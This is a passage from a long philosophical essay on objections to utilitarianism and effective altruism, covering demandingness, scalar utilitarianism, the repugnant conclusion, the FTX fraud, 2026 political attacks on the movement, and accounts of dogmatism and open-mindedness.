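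David Sobel questions what counts as demanding. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent though reduced life with one, and Sally will die without one of them. Critics say it would be too demanding to require Joe to give up a kidney. Sobel asks why a morality that lets Joe refuse isn't too demanding on Sally, who loses her life. Calling only the requirement on Joe too demanding assumes that the losses a morality requires matter more than the losses it allows. A consequentialist rejects that distinction, so the objection can't persuade her to give up her theory.

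Sobel is right that the demandingness objection doesn't provide an independent argument, but it can still remind undecided people that they believe in prerogatives. Someone who finds it obvious that Joe may keep his kidney has a reason to keep the distinction that Sobel asks her to justify. However, ordinary morality can also demand more than utilitarianism does. If Sally could save her life only by stealing Joe's kidney, most people would say she must not steal it, even though she will die.

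Scalar utilitarians respond by giving up the idea of duty that creates the problem. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross 2006) argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees, such as better and worse.

| Mara gives | Lives saved | Maximising utilitarian, if £15,000 is the best she can do | Scalar utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Wrong | Worst |
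| £3,000 | 1 | Wrong | Better |
| £15,000 | 5 | Right | Best |

As with Sophie's rescues, the maximiser judges the first two choices alike. The scalar utilitarian distinguishes between them, and she doesn't have to say that Mara does wrong by giving £3,000. She decides separately whether to blame Mara, by looking at the effects of blame. If criticism would lead people who give a tenth to give nothing, she will praise them.

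One objection to scalar utilitarianism is that it makes no demands and gives people too little guidance. *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism* addresses this objection and offers a version of the theory meant to deal with demandingness better than the usual scalar reply does. The worry about guidance seems exaggerated to me, because a list of routes ranked by speed is a good guide for someone who wants to arrive early.

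On scalar utilitarianism, it isn't wrong for Mara to give less than £15,000, but she still has the most moral reason to give that much. If she found it outrageous that morality should put her family's comfort on the same scale as strangers' lives, this doesn't answer her objection. Scalar utilitarianism also removes wrongness as a basic category for every act, so its defenders can say that a murder is far worse than doing nothing, but not that it is wrong in that basic sense.

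### The repugnant conclusion

So far the number of people has been fixed, but in 1984 Parfit asked what happens when it varies. Suppose population A contains 10 billion people with excellent lives, each with a wellbeing of 80, and population Z contains 10 trillion people with lives barely worth living, each with a wellbeing of 0.1. Total wellbeing is 800 billion in A and 1,000 billion in Z. If the outcome with more total wellbeing is better, then Z is better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion. Parfit also described Z as a more plausible utility monster than Nozick's, because its huge total comes from the number of lives, which we can imagine, rather than from one impossibly good life.

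The conclusion follows from adding up wellbeing, whatever wellbeing consists of, so total utilitarians who count knowledge and friendship as part of wellbeing face it as much as hedonists do. Utilitarians who compare populations in other ways can avoid it, but each of these ways has its own problems.

| How to compare populations | A | Z | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 800 billion | 1,000 billion | Z |
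| Average wellbeing | 80 | 0.1 | A |
| Total wellbeing above a critical level of 10 per person | 700 billion | −99,000 billion | A |
| Wellbeing of people who will exist whatever we do, if A and Z have no members in common | 0 | 0 | Neither |

*Average utilitarians* prefer A, but they can also prefer to create misery. In a population of 1,000 people at a welfare level of 80, adding one person in torment, at −100, lowers the average to about 79.8, while adding 1,000 happy people at 70 lowers it to 75. An average utilitarian must say that adding the tormented person is better.

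*Critical-level utilitarians* subtract a fixed level, here 10, from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. They have a similar problem. A life at 5 is worth living, but it counts as −5, so 100 such lives count as −500. One life of torment at −100 counts as −110, so on their view it is better than the 100 lives worth living. They also face a milder version of Parfit's conclusion, because on their view more than 7 trillion people at 10.1 would be better than A.

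Counting only people who will exist whatever we do avoids both results. But if a couple know that any child they have will live in constant pain, this view gives them no reason, for the child's sake, not to have one.

Non-utilitarians may think that they can leave this puzzle to utilitarians. However, there is an argument for the repugnant conclusion that doesn't begin by adding up wellbeing. Start with 10 billion people at 100 and take two steps:

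1. Raise everyone to 101 and add another 10 billion people at 49. Everybody who already existed is better off, and the new people are glad to be alive, so this seems to be an improvement.
2. Change the wellbeing of all 20 billion people to 80. The total rises from 1,500 billion to 1,600 billion, the average rises from 75 to 80, and the inequality disappears. This seems to be an improvement too.

If both steps are improvements, 20 billion people at 80 are better than 10 billion at 100. If we repeat the process, doubling the population and lowering wellbeing by a fifth each time, after twenty rounds there are about 10 quadrillion people with a wellbeing of about 1. To avoid concluding that this outcome is better than the original, we must reject one of the steps or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better than the starting point.

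A deontologist could reject the second step if it meant taking something from the original people without their consent. But this objection wouldn't apply if she were comparing two possible futures in which nobody now alive would lose anything. She would then need a way to rank populations, or a reason to think they can't be ranked. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which seems very hard to deny. Every complete theory of population therefore has some repugnant implication, though critics can still think that total utilitarianism's is among the worst.

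Some utilitarians accept Z. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that most people's lives are much closer to those in Z than they like to think. Others say we react against Z because we grasp large numbers poorly, since 10 trillion people feel much the same to us as 10 billion. We may also be picturing lives that are not worth living. The lives Parfit describes, with little in them but muzak and potatoes, are dull but contain no suffering.

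Ponthiere recalls a case from the economist Tyler Cowen that involves only one person, who could have either 200 ecstatic years at 100 units of wellbeing each, a total of 20,000, or a very long life at 0.01 units a year. The dull life has the higher total if it lasts more than two million years, yet most of us would choose the 200 years. Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons can't explain that preference, since nobody else is involved, so anyone who shares it has to say why small goods should stop adding up even within a single life.

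## Do the objections to utilitarianism also count against effective altruism?

Philosophers who criticise effective altruism have drawn mostly on Bernard Williams's attack on utilitarianism, which predates the movement. Some of the objections are weaker against effective altruism, because people can pursue it part-time, and others may be stronger. The critics, however, assume that whatever refutes utilitarianism also refutes effective altruism.

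### Two reviews from 2015

In *How and how not to be good*, Gray (2015) reviewed Singer's 2015 book on effective altruism for the New York Review of Books. He objected to what Williams had called *negative responsibility*, the idea that we are responsible for evils we could have prevented. Gray thought accepting it would compromise people's moral integrity. He wrote that for many of us, a world that valued our projects and attachments only as means to the general good would be "hardly worth living in".

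Srinivasan's *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* reviewed MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. She argued that you should console a grieving friend because he is your friend, even if you could do more good elsewhere and have not met some quota of good deeds. She also thought you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages, even if the good effects outweighed the harm, because it is your life and it matters morally what you do with it.

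The example of the friend is a fair challenge to a utilitarian, who has to justify every evening by its results. But MacAskill's definition of effective altruism covers only the resources a person devotes to the project, so someone who gives away a tenth of her income can spend the evening with her friend without calculating anything. The mortgage example applies better to effective altruism, because effective altruists do give career advice. Lim, in *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, cites a 2014 paper by MacAskill for the recommendation to take high-paying jobs, including some morally controversial ones, in order to donate.

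In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan replied that "there is no essential dependence of effective altruism on utilitarianism". He accepted that many effective altruists, perhaps most, are utilitarians. But Singer and Unger had argued from judgments about particular rescues, so a critic has to find a mistake in those arguments rather than repeat Williams's objections to utilitarianism. This reply works better for Singer's moderate principle than for his strong one, which gives our own projects no extra weight. Gray's objection therefore applies to Singer but not to everyone who gives effectively.

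Srinivasan also complained that MacAskill treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and overlooks collective solutions to poverty. McMahan answered that he is not a state and can decide only what he himself will do. He compared the complaint to condemning a doctor for treating the victims of a war instead of working to eliminate its causes. The complaint isn't really about utilitarianism, since a utilitarian should work for political reform whenever that would do more good.

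### Would the same excuse permit killing?

McMahan also attacked Williams's objection itself. Suppose Mara needs £3,000 for a project that means a great deal to her, and the same £3,000 would save a stranger's life. The critics say she may keep the money because it is her life and her project. Now suppose she could get the £3,000 only by killing a stranger. It is still her life and her project, and the project matters to her just as much. If those facts excuse her from saving a stranger, McMahan argued, they should also excuse her for killing one, which nobody accepts. Shelly Kagan had made a similar argument in the 1980s against Samuel Scheffler, who wanted to add prerogatives to consequentialism without adding constraints.

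A critic can answer that the reason not to kill is much stronger than the reason to save. In Pummer's terms, Mara might have a permitting reason of strength 25 to protect her project, a requiring reason of 10 to save the stranger and a requiring reason of 1,000 not to kill the stranger. She may then refuse to save but may not kill. This is consistent, but it relies on a moral difference between killing and letting die, which the importance of one's own life doesn't establish.

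Srinivasan can give this answer because she thinks what we ourselves do has special importance, as her mortgage example shows. McMahan's argument therefore defeats critics who appeal only to the importance of their own projects, but not those who also believe in constraints. Pummer, however, believes in both constraints and prerogatives and still thinks it is wrong to give to the weaker charity.

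### Thick and thin versions

In 2017, as Lim explains, the political philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished a *thin* version of effective altruism from a *thick* one. On the thin version, people should do the most good they can on the basis of good evidence. The thick version adds a broadly consequentialist morality, welfarism, and a preference for tools such as randomised trials. Gabriel knew that not all effective altruists accept the thick version, but he criticised it because he thought it explained many of their judgments.

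John Halstead and several other effective altruists replied that arguments against what some members believe need not count against the definition of effective altruism, which allows many moral views, causes and methods. Lim accepts this but questions whether effective altruists can then criticise people who donate to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, as they often do. The foundation spends about $7,500 to grant the wish of one seriously ill child, when about $3,400 could save a life. If effective altruists are neutral about what is valuable, the donor may have made no mistake, because she may simply value different things.

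Lim's argument fits some other donors better than it fits someone who pays for a child's wish. That donor presumably cares about the child's happiness, so she and the effective altruist agree that wellbeing matters. Unless she thinks she owes more to children in her own country, she has no obvious reason to prefer one wish to two lives. A donor who supports an opera house because she thinks great art is valuable in itself disagrees with effective altruists at a more basic level, and they need welfarism as a premise to argue that she is wrong.

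MacAskill's definition of effective altruism includes welfarism as a working assumption. Arguments that art or equality has value of its own therefore count against effective altruism as well as utilitarianism, although effective altruists can respond by revising the assumption.

### Poison and epicycles

Erik Hoel (2022), in *Why I am not an effective altruist*, argued that effective altruism inherits a "poison" from utilitarianism, which is the theory's tendency to produce repugnant verdicts, such as approving of a surgeon who murders people for their organs. Effective altruists can accept these verdicts or dilute the poison by adding rules against them. Hoel compared these rules to the epicycles that Greek astronomers added to the planets' orbits to make a mistaken theory fit what they saw. If effective altruists dilute the poison enough, he thought, they will be left with something almost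 nobody disagrees with, such as the advice to help people.

The comparison fits a utilitarian who adds a rule to avoid each counterexample, but not a deontologist who gives to malaria charities. The deontologist believed that murder was wrong before she heard of effective altruism, and that belief isn't an attempt to rescue utilitarianism, because she never accepted it.

Hoel also said that good and bad things are only *partially ordered*, meaning that we can rank some pairs but not others. For example, he said that no number of hiccups could justify feeding a little girl to sharks. But if we couldn't rank hiccups against shark attacks, we couldn't say that sparing the girl matters more. Hoel needs to claim instead that some harms are worse than any number of trivial ones. Effective altruists can accept that claim and still compare one case of blindness with a hundred, though they will find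 it harder to rank causes that offer very different kinds of benefit.

The journalist Jesse Singal, who gives part of his newsletter's profits to GiveWell each year, thought Hoel had explained why he wasn't a utilitarian, which is different from objecting to effective altruism. In *Some Criticisms Of Effective Altruism Are Silly And Far Too Hypothetical*, Singal writes that his donation commits him to wanting this money to do as much good as possible and to wanting charities to be accountable, but not to neglecting his own children because the money would help more children elsewhere.

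Hoel had conceded much of this. He compared utilitarianism to Newton's physics, which works well for cannonballs and badly for galaxies, and he wrote that effective altruists add a lot of good to the world. He worried that they seek out moral dilemmas, such as by telling someone who would be happier as a playwright to become a stockbroker. That advice can be bad for the person who takes it, but someone who rejects it can still choose carefully between charities.

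### The attacks of autumn 2026

Effective altruism became a political issue in the United States in September 2026, but the attacks on it concerned AI and did not depend on an objection to utilitarianism. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that shares in chip makers fell after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI companies needed to "pace" development. President Trump then denounced people who warn about the dangers of AI, and the Department of War posted a picture of him with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism." Earlier in the year its secretary, Pete Hegseth, had mocked "defective altruism" when Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration was casting effective altruists as the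 enemy because they focus on reducing harm from AI.

In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) did raise philosophical objections. He was responding to the insects essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, which many people had been ridiculing. Smith started from a case that makes utilitarianism attractive. Elon Musk wouldn't notice losing $1 billion, which would give 10,000 working-class people $100,000 each. But he argued that the same reasoning could favour a society in which one person suffers endless torture while millions live in bliss, and that it doesn't explain how to weigh the wellbeing of people who may never exist.

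Smith acknowledged that none of these problems was new. He connected them to effective altruism on the grounds that the movement had produced the insects essay. After the essay spread, its author added a note that his conclusion is a minority view among both utilitarians and effective altruists. The movement's surveys support his claim about effective altruists.

One of Smith's questions does concern what effective altruists fund. He asks what chance of human extinction we should accept in exchange for a chance of utopia, and points out that the answer depends on how we weigh survival against quality of life. Donors to AI safety have to take a view on this, and so does a government that wants AI companies to move faster, whatever moral theory its officials prefer.

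In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) replied to the Department of War on 20 October without mentioning utilitarianism. He repeated the drowning child argument and said that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save over 340,000 lives, which works out at about $4,100 a life. He also rejected a White House memo's charge that the movement puts "shrimp over families".

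These results are good evidence against the view that effective altruists achieve nothing. They don't resolve Smith's puzzles, which would remain even if the charities had saved ten times as many people. They also don't settle how much a shrimp should count, though most of the money Singer was defending went to people. Conservative writers were still attacking the movement in December, when Atwell (2026) wrote about its harm to people in *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*, for the site Townhall.

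### A theory and a project

The philosopher Jeff Sebo explains why some objections carry over better than others. Sebo (2023), in *Esoteric Altruism*, starts from the difference between a moral theory and a practical project. The purpose of a theory is to be correct, even if nobody uses it. The purpose of a project is, at least in part, to be carried out. He applies this difference to four objections:

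| Objection | What a utilitarian can say | What an effective altruist can say | Force against effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Demandingness*: it asks too much of us | Morality may really ask that much | People can commit part of their time and money | Weaker |
| *Injustice*: it permits wronging some people to help others | Such acts usually backfire, or are right when they don't | Members should keep the constraints they already accept | Weaker |
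| *Cluelessness*: nobody knows what does the most good | An act can be right although nobody knows it | Some acts predictably do good | Possibly stronger |
| *Esotericism*: believing it may do harm | A theory can be true although nobody should believe it | Aiming at the most good helps people achieve it | Possibly stronger |

The answer to the demandingness objection works for anyone who accepts Sebo's account of effective altruism, on which people may take part as much or as little as they like. Berkey can't use this answer because he includes a duty to contribute, but that duty is far less demanding than Singer's strong principle.

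The answer to the injustice objection varies among effective altruists, since Sebo leaves them to apply whatever moral commitments they independently accept. A Kantian accepts a rule against lying, while a utilitarian has only her belief that lying usually does more harm than good.

### Cluelessness

Most of an act's effects happen long after it, and nobody can foresee them. Suppose Mara's gift saves Esther from malaria. Esther's descendants might include a scientist who cures a disease, or a general who starts a war. Over several centuries, these effects could easily matter more than the fifty years Esther gains. If Mara has no more reason to expect the scientist than the general, the two possibilities cancel out and she can base her decision on the effects she can foresee.

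The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that the problem is harder when we have reasons on both sides and don't know how to weigh them. Saving children may make a country richer, or it may help a bad government stay in power by doing its work for it. Suppose that saving Esther does 50 units of foreseeable good, and that its distant effects will be either 1,000 units good or 1,000 units bad. If the good outcome has a 55% chance, Mara's gift is worth 150 units on average. If it has a 45% chance, the gift is worth −50. If she can't tell which figure is closer to the truth, she doesn't know whether to expect her gift to do more good than harm.

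A utilitarian can still say that Mara's gift is right or wrong. Effective altruists need more than that, because they promise to find out which gifts do the most good, and if that is impossible, they have nothing to do.

Sebo reports that global priorities researchers mostly think weighing benefits and harms is still useful in some cases. They believe people can identify at least some acts that make a good future more likely, such as reducing the risk of extinction or extending moral concern to more beings. These examples aren't very reassuring, because whether it is good for humanity to survive depends on how people in the far future will live and treat animals, which is the sort of thing we know least about.

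Effective altruists who aren't utilitarians have a simpler reply to the cluelessness objection. Nobody thinks a doctor careless for treating a patient without considering what the patient's great-grandchildren will do. A follower of Ross could likewise understand her duty to help people as a duty to do what she can foresee will help them, and look for the charity that does most by that standard. A classical utilitarian counts a benefit equally whenever it occurs, so she can't ignore effects just because they are distant. Cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem for donors who want the best total outcome for all time than for donors who want to prevent as much malaria as they can.

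### A project that nobody should believe in?

The esotericism objection is that people might do the most good by not trying to. Sidgwick accepted that a utilitarian might have to keep her theory secret if most people would misapply it, and Sebo thinks utilitarians are right to accept this possibility. If the world would be happier without utilitarians, they should burn the books of Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick and persuade everybody, themselves included, that morality consists of the Ten Commandments, but their theory would still be true. Effective altruism, however, would in effect have ended if its supporters had to burn the books of Singer, Ord and MacAskill and tell people to support their local charities.

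Every project is indirect to some extent. People who try hard to be happy often fail, and do better by finding work and friends they enjoy. A footballer who wants to win the World Cup shouldn't decide whether to pass by estimating how each option affects the chance of winning it, though the goal can still guide how she trains. Sebo describes three ways in which effective altruism could go further than this:

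- *Very indirect reasoning*. Hardly anyone might ever need to think about the most good. Effective altruism would then resemble a club for looking at planets that calls itself a string theory club because string theory may explain everything, planets included.
- *Deceiving others*. Some people might use the idea well and others so badly that its supporters should keep it secret.
- *Deceiving oneself*. Even the most careful people might do more good if they stopped believing in the aim.

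The case for secrecy depends on how many people misuse the idea and how much damage they do. Suppose 1,000 people hear of effective altruism. If 990 of them each save one life and 10 each cause 200 deaths through reckless schemes, there are 1,010 more deaths than if nobody had heard of it. If better teaching cut the reckless group to 2 and the other 998 each saved a life, there would be 598 fewer deaths.

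Sebo proposes teaching the idea along with its limits. He thinks effective altruists should promote longtermism, for example, only when they can also explain why people should respect rights and reason indirectly. They may have to keep some facts secret, such as information that would help someone make a biological weapon, but people in many fields do that. They may also need to care about their families and careers for their own sake while believing in theory that these are means to something larger. Sebo thinks this tension is common and that people can live with it. He concludes that effective altruism is partly esoteric, in a harmless way, but says the question remains open.

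Sebo also argues that the objection rests on an implausible assumption, that people can reliably weigh benefits and harms only when discovering that they can't. But an investor can learn that she is bad at picking shares by comparing her last hundred trades with the market average, and she doesn't need to be good at picking shares to do that. Checking a method's record is often easier than using the method. GiveWell can check some of its work this way, by comparing death rates in places with and without bednets. Nobody can yet check how well people have done at improving the far future, so Sebo's argument is less help there.

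### FTX

To many critics, Sam Bankman-Fried seemed to prove that the constraints don't hold. Torres (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the movement "produced" him. In 2012 he had lunch with MacAskill, who was encouraging students to take well-paid jobs and donate much of what they earned, a plan known as *earning to give*. Bankman-Fried worked in finance, founded the trading firm Alameda Research and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and became one of the movement's largest funders. FTX collapsed in November 2022 because Alameda had been spending FTX customers' deposits.

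A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison the following March, and found that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

The evidence about his moral views came mainly from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution. She said that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, and that he thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't work and the only rule that mattered was to maximise utility. She also recalled him saying that he would flip a coin that destroyed the world on tails if heads made it more than twice as good.

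If heads made the world 2.04 times as good, each flip would raise its average value by 2%. A risk-neutral person who accepted the first flip for that reason would accept the next one too. After ten flips the average value would be 22% higher, but the chance that anything was left would be 1 in 1,024. A utilitarian doesn't have to be risk-neutral, so utilitarianism alone doesn't require accepting this gamble.

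The trial established that Bankman-Fried lied and took the money. Jurors didn't have to decide whether he did it for charity, and he denied intending to defraud anyone. Much of the money went to paying Alameda's debts and to investments, property and political donations. In messages to a Vox reporter soon after the collapse, he agreed that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. So he may have been a sincere utilitarian who reasoned badly, or his philosophy may have been mostly good publicity.

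Singal, writing that month, quoted the columnist Zeeshan Aleem, who blamed the movement's "ends-justify-the-means extremist logic". But leaders of the movement had written against such reasoning. Lim quotes 2017 advice from Todd and MacAskill not to take a career for the greater good if it "directly causes significant harm". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord warned people working on the largest risks never to act without integrity, however much was at stake. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before FTX collapsed, MacAskill wrote that calculations that favour doing harm for good ends are almost never correct in practice, and that people should respect constraints against harming others.

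Most utilitarian philosophers would have condemned the fraud too. Hare's two-level theory tells people to follow rules against stealing because they so often misjudge the exceptions, and Bankman-Fried's losses were a good example of this. By Ellison's account, though, he rejected that argument for following rules. A utilitarian can tell him that he calculated badly, but not that taking the customers' money was wrong however the calculation came out.

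Both sides drew the conclusion they already favoured. After the sentencing, the philosopher Leif Wenar wrote in *Wired* that Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" should also go on trial. Richard Pettigrew criticised Wenar's argument, and Schliesser (2024), in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, called Pettigrew's criticism rather sensible. Defenders could point to the thousands of members who give away part of their salaries and have not defrauded anyone. Critics could answer that nobody had checked whether one of the movement's most powerful members accepted the constraints set out in its books. In 2023 *Time* reported that former colleagues had warned some of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct as early as 2018.

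One fraud can't show that effective altruists are more likely than other people to commit fraud, because plenty of financiers with no moral theory also steal. But it does show that writing constraints into a definition is not enough to prevent one. Those constraints come from members who mostly lean towards utilitarianism and who, Law and colleagues found, are more accepting of instrumental harm than other people. The injustice objection therefore has little force against the definition, but it gives the people who run the movement a good reason to adopt independent audits, conflict-of-interest rules and limits on what a single donor controls.

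The argument resumed in 2026, when Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, hired Ellison as an administrator. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) describes considerable uproar over the hire. Hiring someone who has admitted her crime and testified about it doesn't mean approving of the crime, though donors may reasonably want to know what she will have access to.

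In November 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen instead drew a lesson about prediction. The staff of the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on preventing human extinction, had not foreseen the end of their own fund, so he became more sceptical of their ability to predict larger disasters. This is a version of the cluelessness objection supported by evidence. Donors therefore have reason to be wary of confident forecasts about the next few centuries, but not to doubt that bednets prevent malaria, which researchers have tested in randomised trials.

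## What makes a person dogmatic?

Critics may call someone dogmatic if she hears all these objections and remains a utilitarian, and she may say the same about them. *Dogmatism* (Paul and Stoeger, 2024) shows how scholars' use of the word changed from Victorian Britain to Cold War America, so it helps to begin with a definition.

### Battaly's definition

Heather Battaly (2018), in *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?*, counts people as dogmatic if they are unwilling to engage seriously with relevant alternatives to something they already believe. Her example is Paul, who thinks that criminals can never change. He finds the idea of educating prisoners ridiculous, and when he sees an article in favour of helping them return to society, he scrolls past it. Each part of the definition does some work:

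- *A belief already held*. Pauline has no opinion about prisoners, and forms one while ignoring half the evidence. She is closed-minded but not dogmatic, because she had no belief to protect.
- *Unwillingness*. A man whose upbringing exposed him to only one view may be unable to take others seriously, however much he would like to. Battaly calls him closed-minded too, but not dogmatic, and he may not be to blame.
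- *Serious engagement*. Paul notices the article but never asks whether its argument is any good. Engaging seriously with an idea means judging it on its merits, and someone can do that and still reject it.
- *Relevant alternatives*. Nobody has to study the case for a flat earth before believing that the earth is round.

Closed-mindedness is broader than dogmatism because it includes being unable, as well as unwilling, to consider alternatives, and because people can be closed-minded about questions, sources and methods before they have formed a belief. Someone can be dogmatic about one subject and open-minded about everything else.

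Relevance is the hardest part to apply. Battaly mentions two standards. On the first, an alternative is relevant if it is likely to be true. On the second, it is relevant if the person has good reason to think it is likely to be true. The first is little use in a dispute about utilitarianism, since the two sides disagree about which theories are likely to be true. The second is easier to apply but also easier to abuse. A utilitarian who has already decided that intuitions about cases are worthless may conclude that she has no reason to consider the surgeon and his five patients. But she was dogmatic in reaching that decision if she didn't consider the arguments for trusting intuitions.

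### When closed-mindedness does no harm

Battaly thinks closed-mindedness is usually a vice because of its effects. Paul's attitude preserves a false belief and stops him from learning that it is false. Closed-mindedness can do harm even when the belief is true. If you refuse to listen to complaints about your dog and the dog happens to be well behaved, you keep a true belief but may never come to know that it is true.

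She allows some exceptions. A researcher close to a discovery may ignore a new article on her topic to finish her work, and this single closed-minded act may produce more knowledge than it prevents. A settled habit of closed-mindedness can also help people who live among falsehoods. In George Orwell's Oceania, where the government insists that two and two make five, a woman who knows better should refuse to consider the claim seriously. If she kept reopening the question, she would waste her time and might end up believing the Ministry of Truth.

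Neither exception does much to excuse a philosopher who ignores opposing arguments. The need to finish a book is a good reason to ignore an article for a few months but not for a whole career. And a utilitarian whose colleagues publish careful arguments for other theories is not being fed propaganda, as the citizens of Orwell's Oceania are.

### Other accounts

In the 3:AM interview *Vices of the Mind*, the philosopher Quassim Cassam defines an epistemic vice as a personal failing that systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge. The failing may be a character trait, an attitude or a way of thinking. The Cardiff University post *How Closed-Mindedness Obstructs Effective Inquiry* (2017) gives George W. Bush as an example of closed-mindedness. According to the CIA analyst John Nixon, whom it cites, Bush was interested only in evidence that fitted his preconceptions,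 such as his belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But the post adds that good inquirers must not change their minds too easily either, or they would never finish an inquiry.

In their 2007 book *Intellectual Virtues*, Robert Roberts and Jay Wood describe a virtue of firmness, which people can lack by giving up beliefs at the first difficulty or by holding them too rigidly. On their account, a dogmatic person tends to respond irrationally to objections and contrary evidence, so some people who respond to their critics are still dogmatic. Battaly describes Samuel Cartwright, a nineteenth-century American doctor who believed that slaves had no will of their own. He acknowledged that people escaped from slavery, but invented a mental illness to explain it.

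Khorasanee (2024), in *Being Open-Minded about Open-Mindedness*, divides open-mindedness into three stages:

1. You don't screen out claims because of their conclusion or their source.
2. You assess the claims you consider impartially, with the same methods and care that you would apply to any other claim of that kind.
3. You change your beliefs to fit your assessment.

People can fail at any stage. Khorasanee imagines a Democratic senator who receives a report arguing that Donald Trump was better for the country than many believe. She fails at the first stage if she refuses to read it because she dislikes him. She fails at the second if she reads it but questions its economic analysis far more harshly than that of other reports. She fails at the third if she finds the analysis convincing but remains exactly as sure as before that his policies hurt the economy.

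Khorasanee leaves relevance out of the definition because people can judge what is relevant with an open or a closed mind. On this account, someone who ignores a flat-earther is being closed-minded, but with good reason. Battaly would say he isn't being closed-minded. Khorasanee and Battaly agree about what he should do, but Khorasanee's version has the advantage that anyone who closes her mind must give a reason.

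Some reasons for declining to debate a view have nothing to do with evidence. Cassam thinks that people who want to know that the Holocaust happened should find out what is wrong with the deniers' arguments rather than dismiss them. Khorasanee replies that this work can be painful and falls more heavily on some people than others. The philosopher Eva Kittay has described the emotional strain of debating whether her disabled daughter has the moral status of a person. Peter Singer has questioned the moral status of people with severe cognitive disabilities, so a critic of utilitarianism who declines to discuss this with him need not be dogmatic.

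### May you ignore evidence against what you know?

In a 1972 lecture, the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument that seems to make dogmatism rational. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes his steps. Applied to a parked car, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* uses, they go roughly like this:

1. Mara knows that her car is in the car park.
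2. If the car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading, because it points to something false.
3. So Mara knows that any such evidence is misleading.
4. Above all, Mara wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should resolve now not to let any such evidence influence her.

Then Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a truck towing away a car just like hers. By this reasoning, Mara should dismiss his report, a phone call from the towing company, and even the sight of the empty parking space. That conclusion is absurd, although each step toward it looks reasonable.

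Gilbert Harman, who published the paradox in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Mara knows where her car is before she talks to Doug. After hearing him, she may no longer know this, and if so, she no longer knows that his report is misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she was 99% sure the car was there, and that Doug would make such a report half the time if a truck had taken her car and one time in a thousand if it hadn't. By the rules of probability, her confidence should fall to about 17%, so the grounds she had this morning are no longer good enough for her belief.

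Kripke pointed out that Mara could resolve in advance to avoid the evidence that would destroy her knowledge, for instance by not answering Doug's calls. Vulich replies in *The Epistemic Vice of Dogmatism* that a bad disposition is bad even if nothing ever triggers it. There is something wrong with a man who would kill anyone he saw wearing pink polka dots, even if he never sees anyone wearing them. Avoiding evidence is also a poor way to make decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that if evidence takes no money, time or effort to get, people can expect to choose at least as well with it as without it.

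Weak evidence is harder for Harman to explain. Suppose Mara learns only that a tow truck was in the street, which had a 50% chance of being true if her car was towed and a 25% chance if it wasn't. Her confidence that her car wasn't towed should fall from 99% to 98%. She presumably still knows where her car is, so Harman's answer doesn't apply, but it would be dogmatic to ignore the truck. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that we must either accept some dogmatism or deny that people may disregard evidence they know is misleading.

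In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) tries to avoid both by rejecting step 3. Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher told the class. She also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie said the school had cancelled it, she would have no good reason to think Bobbie wrong. Simpson infers that Elena knows about the exam without knowing that all evidence against it is misleading. This explains why she should listen to Bobbie. The drawback is that Elena can know that the exam is tomorrow, see that this implies any evidence to the contrary is misleading, and still not know that such evidence is misleading.

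Like the tow truck, an objection to a moral theory may be too weak to make a reasonable person give up her belief but still strong enough to lower her confidence a little.

### Dismissing arguments you can't answer

In *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl (2024) argues for a version of Kripke's conclusion in three steps. First, people can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though they have studied an argument against it and can't find a flaw in that argument. Second, people should do whatever their knowledge gives them decisive reason to do. For example, someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it. Third, the fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become less confident because of it. So people who know that an argument is misleading should not be open to persuasion by it.

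The first step, that you can know something even if you can't find the flaw in an argument against it, is the most surprising. In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, Fantl supports it with the case of a murderer who learns that the police have found someone else's fingerprints on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, but he still knows that he did it. You can also know that 1 doesn't equal 0 even if you can't spot the division by zero in a trick proof. Fantl thinks the same can be true in ethics, politics and religion. He would find it more surprising for a well-supported belief to be false than for a clever person to produce a misleading argument he can't fault, which he says happens to him all the time.

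This defence works best for amateurs. If an argument depends on statistics that you can't evaluate, you would probably miss any mistake in it, so your failure to find one is little evidence that the argument is sound. A moral philosopher who can't find a flaw in an argument about morality has less of an excuse, because her training should help her find one. Fantl's defence is therefore weaker for professional defenders and critics of utilitarianism than for their students.

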